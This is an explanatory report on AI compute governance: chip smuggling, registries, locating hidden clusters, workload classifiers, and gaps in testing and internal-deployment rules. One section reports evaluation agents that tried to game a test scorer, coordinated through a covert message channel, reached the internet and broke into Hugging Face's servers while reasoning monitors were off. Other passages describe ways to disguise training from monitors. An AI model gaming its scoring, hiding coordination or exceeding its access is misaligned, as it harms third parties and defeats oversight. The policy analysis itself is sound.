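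The Megaspeed case is large but unproven. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI uses, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI therefore puts the number of diverted chips anywhere from zero to 50,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

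The US government no longer disputes that chips are being smuggled. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, confirmed this to Congress in February 2026, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. A congresswoman at the same hearing said BIS had only 11 officers checking buyers overseas. Peters suggested that fines might start at four times the value of the illegal sale. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler might make $1 million on a $1 million shipment. A $4 million fine would cancel the expected profit only if at least a quarter of such shipments led to a fine. Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but many smugglers who are exposed never pay a fine.

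### Nvidia's change of position

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and is easy to track, and that customers monitor themselves because they want to keep buying from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025) objects that smugglers move stolen cars across borders. Most servers are also much lighter than two tons.

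Two months later, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally. Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025) reports Nvidia's reply that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because data centres need service and support. Smuggled chips are probably harder to maintain, but buyers who pay well above the normal price must expect to get enough use from them to justify it.

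According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang again told an interviewer in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion". By then, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list.

Jensen Huang changed his position in December 2026, shortly after Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive. On 1 December, two House committees questioned him in private, and Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*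 (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

Huang still maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and never knowingly diverted chips. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips reach China from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

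The explanation is plausible, given how often a chip can change hands, but it also weakens his earlier denials. If Nvidia couldn't see what happened three sales later, its lack of evidence was little reason to think diversion wasn't happening. His admission confirms that smuggling takes place, but it doesn't show whether Epoch AI's estimate is too high or too low.

### Chips without a known owner

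Smuggled chips are only part of the hardware that outsiders can't locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI has also identified facilities that house 15% of the total, or about 3 million.

These numbers are probably H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents as roughly 5% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The distinction matters because an inspector has to count actual chips.

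The two percentages measure different things. At least 12.7 million H100-equivalents have a known owner but are not in a facility that Epoch AI has identified. Most of them are hardly secret. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could verify from public sources. Companies like Microsoft or Google know where their own chips are, so a government could find out by asking them.

The remaining 4.5 million have no identified corporate owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China, without naming a company, and puts the other 3.36 million in a mixed category of smaller companies and unknown owners. That category is what remains after subtracting the known owners from total sales, so any mistake in the subtraction changes its size. In early 2026, for example, Epoch AI did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips and overstated the category by around a million H100-equivalents.

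Even a correct figure wouldn't show that anyone had a hidden cluster, because it doesn't show how the chips are distributed. The 3.36 million chips could be spread over 33,600 universities, hospitals and small firms with 100 each. On the assumptions used earlier, each would then need about 80 years for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and they couldn't easily combine their chips. Or one owner could have a million of the chips in a single cluster, enough for ten such runs in a month.

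Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A hidden cluster that large is very unlikely because it would need about a gigawatt of power, but the bound is too loose to rule out many smaller ones. A known owner can also leave a cluster out of its declaration.

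### Three tasks, and why the third fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, ask what it would take to enforce an international limit on AI development. They divide the work into three tasks:

1. Keep monitored chips within the rules.
2. Bring every new chip under control.
3. Find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think the first two could be solved with enough political will, even if the agreement covered quite small clusters. Inspectors who control a building can watch what the chips do and cut the power if they remain in doubt. A lower threshold makes this more expensive, because there are more buildings to watch, but not impossible. New chips come from a handful of factories, and in the worst case governments could halt production. A secret factory might become feasible if much simpler chips were good enough, but it would still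 be larger and easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

The third task is different because inspectors don't know where to start. As the clusters they need to find get smaller, their buildings look more ordinary, their electricity bills resemble those of more businesses, and fewer people know about them. Inspectors then have weaker clues and more places to search, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these pay more attention to the first task than to the other two.

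If governments solved the second of these three tasks, they would have to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement began. The smuggling cases show that they haven't solved it, although nobody has yet tried the full tracking from factory to data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. They analyse only the technical side, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

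### What could reveal a hidden data centre?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities as small as about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner does not try to hide them. Cooling is the most useful clue, as the table shows.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Labelled data centres worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size | 335–1,325 above 10 MW |
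| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 above 0.1 MW |

The 10-megawatt figure is based on one test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures, found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find facilities smaller than 10 megawatts.

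The limit will also correspond to more than 10,000 H100s as chips become more efficient, because satellites can spot a building's cooling equipment but not its computing power. If a server with B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s, used 1.5 times as much electricity per chip (an assumed figure), a 10-megawatt building could hold the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a developer willing to wait longer needs fewer chips, which makes a limit on training harder to enforce. The hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s discussed earlier is right at that limit and would take 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. In the same time, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in a building that satellites would probably miss.

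Satellite searches don't need another country's cooperation, but they produce false alarms. Suppose software examines images of a million industrial buildings, ten of which contain hidden data centres, and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. Investigators would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find at most ten data centres. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of a building, and a hostile government can close its airspace.

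Electricity records are another possible clue, because a busy data centre draws about the same amount of power around the clock, while most businesses use less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also draw constant power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so a large, constant load is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that a site is an AI cluster. A facility drawing 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The method also needs the electricity company's help, which a government hiding its own cluster is unlikely to allow.

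Investigators can use sales records to identify a chip's owner, but not always the building it is in. The records are most useful when combined with an on-site count. Journalists found the gap at Megaspeed this way, by comparing the company's imports with what Nvidia had catalogued. Satellite images could have confirmed that Megaspeed's data centres existed, but not that chips were missing from them.

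Intelligence agencies and informers can find chips that leave no visible sign on a building and no trace in shipping documents. According to Tavenner, BIS already uses intelligence, industry tips and voluntary confessions, as well as trade data and visits to buyers. Epoch AI says that when investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments too. Smuggling is therefore easier to discover than to stop, and officials may learn of a shipment a year late, when the chips have long been running somewhere in China. Whistleblowers could reveal where, but a small facility has few people who might come forward.

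Combining several sources improves the odds. If satellites, sales records and informers each had a 50% chance of revealing a cluster, and these chances were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

A determined government would try to defeat all three at once, so the real figure would be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are actively concealed, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

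### A registry that starts late

A registry that begins in a given year can record new chips as they leave the factory. For older chips it depends on owners coming forward and on the detection methods just described. The amount of untracked hardware then changes in two ways each year. Some old chips break or become too inefficient to run, and some new ones escape the registry:

untracked next year = untracked now × (1 − share retired) + new chips × share that escapes

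Suppose a worldwide registry starts in January 2027, when the stock is 40 million H100-equivalents. This is roughly Epoch AI's total of 20 million, apparently for the end of 2025, plus the 23 million it expected Nvidia to make in 2026, minus some retired chips. Owners declare 90% of the stock, leaving 4 million untracked. Each year, owners retire a fifth of both tracked and untracked chips. Factories add 30 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 10 million more each year after that. These are all simplifying assumptions.

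The table compares a registry that records every new chip with one that misses 4% of them. The 4% is the Institute for Progress's assumption about smuggling, applied here to computing power.

| January | World stock (million H100-equivalents) | Untracked if no new chips escape | Untracked if 4% of new chips escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | 4.0 million (10%) | 4.0 million (10%) |
| 2028 | 62 | 3.2 million (5.2%) | 4.4 million (7.1%) |
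| 2030 | 122 | 2.0 million (1.7%) | 6.1 million (5.0%) |
| 2032 | 196 | 1.3 million (0.7%) | 8.6 million (4.4%) |

In the last column, the untracked share falls by more than half while the untracked amount more than doubles. Officials could truthfully report that the registry covered a growing share of the world's chips, even as the amount of untracked computing power grew every year. As in the comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, the share matters more for staying ahead of a rival, and the amount for preventing dangerous training anywhere.

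Over time, the untracked share of all chips approaches the share of new chips that escape tracking, regardless of how many were untracked at the start. Most of the original 4 million are retired by 2032, so a government that can wait five years should worry more about leaks of new chips than about old ones. If it can't wait, the old chips are the bigger problem. Even with no leaks, 1.3 million H100-equivalents would remain untracked in 2032, enough for 13 clusters that could each perform a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. These chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but the registry couldn't confirm this.

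Delay would leave many more chips untracked because the stock grows so quickly. If the same registry began in January 2029, it would have to cover about 90 million H100-equivalents. If 10% went undeclared, 9 million would be untracked, compared with 2.6 million if a perfect registry had been running since 2027.

The assumption about retirement may be too optimistic. Someone who can't legally buy replacements has a reason to keep old chips running, and smuggled chips tend to be fairly new. If untracked chips retired at 10% a year instead of 20%, 2.4 million of the original 4 million would still be working in 2032. But the undeclared chips might mostly belong to small owners who forgot to register or didn't know they had to, and reminders from the sellers could get many of them registered. Sellers can only send reminders if they have kept their records, so a government could usefully require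 them to do so well before its registry is ready.

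## Why does knowing where the chips are not make AI safe?

A company can register all of its chips, keep them where it said they would be, and still use them to train or run a dangerous model. The clearest example so far is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running code.) OpenAI was already well known, and a chip registry would have listed its hardware correctly without preventing the break-in.

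### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed.

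Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. The agents could install software from an internal store, and they found that the store also let them leave each other messages and reach the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

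On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials someone had left exposed online. Over the next few days, agents combined these with previously unknown security flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. The effort was pointless, because most of the agents already had the right flag and the scorer didn't perform the extra check they were trying to fool.

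OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on earlier warnings. One internal team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI's security staff noticed the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

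The outside check on this account is useful but limited. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. But METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so the claim about the monitors rests on OpenAI's word.

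### Can inspectors tell what a known cluster is doing?

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing. They tested workload classification, in which a program infers from a chip's physical behaviour whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI.

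Their program uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, without examining the model or its data. In more than 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then tried 20 ways of disguising training, such as mixing it with ordinary use of a model. Accuracy fell to 43–87% against the hardest disguises when the program had not encountered that kind before.

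Even a 43% detection rate could be enough to notice a large training run. The program wrongly flags about 3% of chips doing other work, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training, it would flag about 300. If the owner secretly trained a model on 1,000 of the chips and the program caught 43% of those, it would flag about 700 in total, and an inspector would notice the difference. But this assumes that the program makes its mistakes independently on each chip. Chips in the same training run behave alike, so a good disguise might hide nearly all of them.

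A more basic problem is that the owner controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid this by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable. Training can be recognized by a brief dip in power when the computer adjusts the model's weights, a step that running a finished model doesn't involve. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

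The classifier was least accurate on a disguise based on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights. When Gargiulo and Kulp hid short bursts of this training among long stretches of ordinary use, the classifier caught 48–88% of cases. Adding a rule that detects a dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises they tested cut training speed by 28–69%. With the same slowdowns, a 10^25 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s would take 41–95 days instead of 29, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more time to notice it.

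An inspector could learn what the owner's declared work looks like and investigate everything else, rather than learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training that he had hidden within ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during almost nine hours of declared work.

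The monitor's weakness is the recording of honest work it uses for comparison. In one test, Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into a 28-minute recording used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of disguised training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with that would have been reassured. Someone therefore has to watch the owner closely while the recording is made.

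### Records and repeat runs

Inspectors could also ask the developer for records of its work and repeat part of that work. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the inspectors can't steal the model.

Repeating a training run may not give the same result. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences grow over millions of training steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that two runs of the same procedure on the same equipment produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Repeating only short stretches should leave the differences less time to grow, but inspectors would still have to decide how large a difference to accept. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would need tests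 for data and code designed to fool a partial repeat.

Repeating the ordinary use of a finished model is easier. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the results usually match exactly if the inspector knows the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip processed together. The number of requests changes constantly, but the developer only has to record one extra number each time. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip, so an inspector might not need the same chips.

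An exact match makes it harder to hide extra work among declared requests, because an extra request can change the rounding of the others. But in Cankaya's tests, the number of requests stopped affecting the rounding when the model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

The table shows how far each method has come.

| Method | Best result so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
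| Classify work from the chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU types | Hardware that stops owners from faking the readings |
| Classify work from an external power sensor | 97% accuracy on models not seen before | Tests on more than one chip, and sensors in data centres |
| Compare power use with a recording of declared work | All 188 periods of hidden training detected | Tests with larger models and on more chips, and a trustworthy recording |
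| Repeat parts of a training run | Designs only | A trusted data centre and a rule for acceptable differences |
| Repeat declared use of a finished model | Exact matches on several GPU types | Developers who keep the necessary records |

None of these technical methods is ready for an agreement between hostile governments. Baker and colleagues expect that states can probably circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that on-site inspectors can often substitute for missing technology.

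Knowing whether chips are training a model or running one may also become less informative. Ansari warns that the two could become harder to tell apart, while developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were finished models in use. A classifier would presumably have correctly labeled OpenAI's chips as running models, and OpenAI could truthfully have declared that it was testing them.

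### Does testing solve the problem?

Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that designs proteins, and one of them leaves out all data on dangerous viruses. The two models could differ greatly in how much they would help a terrorist, but the hardware records would be identical. Someone has to test the models or examine the data to find the difference.

A tester must first check that the company has provided the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the weights match those the company later deploys. They doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

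The larger problem is that tests provide limited evidence of safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. A bad result is therefore a good reason to stop a release, but a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified score doesn't show whether the rule behind it addresses the danger.

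Another limit is that a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered the model in the July incident, which OpenAI never intended to release. Testing itself caused the damage, so tests also need safety rules.

### Models that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in how four laws and proposals treat models that companies use only internally. These models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. For example, an internal research model may be able to change the company's code or start new training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

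The laws are often unclear about which internal uses they cover. The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research and development. An agent that both runs experiments and maintains the company's software would be hard to classify. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use, but neither defines key terms such as "extensively". The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be enforceable only once a company released its system.

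The reports also come at fixed times, while internal models change continuously. California and New York require quarterly summaries. In the Hugging Face case, the first message between agents appeared on 12 May and the attack was over by mid-July, so all of this could have happened between two reports. A report at the end of June might not have helped either, since the managers responsible for the company's security response didn't yet know about the message board.

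Finally, regulators depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist. Internal models don't attract the users, journalists and researchers who notice problems in public ones. New York will register developers, but not their internal models. The federal proposal would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit detailed plans before starting trials. An on-site inspector at OpenAI could have asked in May why agents without internet access were using the internet. But the inspector would have needed access to the agents' logs and enough expertise to interpret them. Three researchers with more than a thousand transcripts had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself says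 are often unreliable.

Investigating an incident could make a repeat less likely. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How better algorithms wear away a threshold

Every rule based on computing power also has an expiry problem, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

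compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

The table shows this for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Each H100 count is the number of chips needed to finish the training run in 30 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Years from now | FLOP if the requirement falls 3x a year | H100s | FLOP if it falls 6x a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 97,500 | 10^26 | 97,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 32,500 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16,300 |
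| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10,800 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,600 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 450 |

Training a model with this ability would take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. Even the draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would no longer cover it after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one. By the third year, the developer could use a cluster small enough for satellites to miss.

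The true rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The sixfold rate is slightly above this range, but the estimate used data only up to 2023, and progress may have accelerated since. Scher also cites research showing that some of the most important improvements help small and large training runs by different amounts. An advance that saves a leading company a lot of computing power may save less on a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips.

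A fixed threshold would still cover the newest models as long as developers kept using more computing power for them, but it would stop covering models that only match older ones in ability. Whether this matters depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help design a pathogen, it remains dangerous when much better models exist, unless defences have improved. Governments can lower the threshold, but then many more harmless owners need a licence.

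### Weights that anyone can download

Someone can use a dangerous model without having trained it. Running a copy of the trillion-weight model takes 25 H100s, which cost $550,000–750,000 at 2025 prices. A registry could list all of them correctly without giving anyone a reason to look closer.

Someone may steal a copy of a model, but often they can download one for free, because some developers publish their weights. These "open-weight" models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag could be quite different for a particular ability, such as finding security flaws. In June 2026, Scher made a rougher judgement that the open-source community was perhaps several months behind.

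If the lag is only a few months, restricting who can train the most powerful models doesn't limit an ability to a few developers for long, because another developer will soon publish something similar. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those its agents used in July. The company sells access to closed models, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the risks of open ones, but the short lag makes its prediction plausible.

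Open weights also have benefits. University researchers can study a model in detail without asking the developer, and small companies can use it without depending on a competitor. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models off the internet without losing these benefits would need a rule based on what a model can do. It can't learn that from the number of chips used for training or their location.

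### Restricting research as well as chips

If better algorithms keep making the thresholds less effective, governments could slow the research that produces those algorithms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could verify compliance, but leaves open exactly which research they should ban.

Monitoring algorithmic research is much harder than verifying the size of a training run. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days. Even the treaty's cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would leave these experiments unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all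 clusters of that size.

Researchers do need more computing power to confirm that an idea works at a large scale, which makes them easier to detect. There are also relatively few of them. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people worldwide are relevant to frontier AI development.

The paper lists 28 measures. Eight target secret projects, including interviews, search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. Twelve apply to known organisations, which might have to accept on-site auditors or let an AI system check their code for forbidden research. Five cover how declared chips are used, and the last three are meant to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

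One of these measures, having inspectors review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, makes good use of hardware tracking. A secret project might develop a new method on a few hidden chips but need a large, monitored cluster to get the full benefit. The review would make it difficult for the project to use its method there.

Scher thinks that a legal ban could reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. If the effect on progress were proportional, which is a generous assumption, even the higher figure would slow a threefold annual improvement to

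3^0.1 ≈ 1.12

or about 12% a year. A threshold would then last for decades instead of a few years. But AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. They are easy to copy and don't become whistleblowers, and a secret project would then need only chips.

Such powers could do serious harm. Scher admits that governments could misuse them for political repression or suppress legitimate research by mistake. A rule about which ideas people may test affects universities and individuals as well as the few companies affected by a limit on training operations. As with the treaty's low cluster threshold, whether this is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

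### What tracking is still good for

Hardware tracking is still useful because it can delay developers, and the rate at which a threshold erodes determines how long the delay lasts. A developer limited to a tenth of the computing power it needs for some ability would have to wait about 25 months for better algorithms to make up the difference if requirements fall threefold a year, or 15 months if they fall sixfold. Governments could use that time to develop better tests and repair vulnerable software, though they might not.

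Tracking also shows who has to answer questions. OpenAI investigated its own systems, linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and then announced what it had found. If the agents had been running on an undeclared cluster whose owner stayed silent, investigators might have struggled to find out whose they were. A registry could help narrow the search to owners with enough hardware to run them.

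A licence also gives a regulator a way to enforce other rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning whenever models at or above a certain level of ability use tools in training or tests, but this is the company's own policy and it can change it. A licensing authority could make the same monitoring a condition for operating any large cluster, so that a competitor couldn't save money by leaving the monitors off. The authority would need inspectors to check that the monitors were running, and the requirement would help only to the extent that the monitors worked.

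### Which rule for which danger?

The rules that apply after a company acquires its chips address different dangers, so a government that adopts only one rule leaves the other dangers unaddressed.

| Later-stage rule | Danger it addresses | Why location data can't address it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and secure isolation during training and tests | Agents that break out before release | The chips stay where they are while the agents act over the internet |
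| Tests before release | A model that helps people do serious harm | Models with very different abilities can come from identical clusters |
| Rules on internal use | Powerful models with few safeguards inside a company | The owner is known, but not what its models are doing |
| Protection of weights | Theft by criminals or foreign governments | A thief takes a copy and leaves the chips behind |
| Identity checks and limits for users | Misuse of a model through its developer's own service | The user may be in another country from the chips |
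| Incident reports and independent investigations | The same failure happening again | A registry contains no information about causes |
| Limits on research | Dangerous abilities that need ever less computing power | Many experiments fit on eight chips |

The timing of these rules matters most for open-weight models. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own servers, it can restrict access the same day. Once a company has published a model's weights, user limits and monitoring no longer work, because people can run the model on their own chips and remove the safeguards. Any test that might change the decision to publish therefore has to be done before the weights are released.
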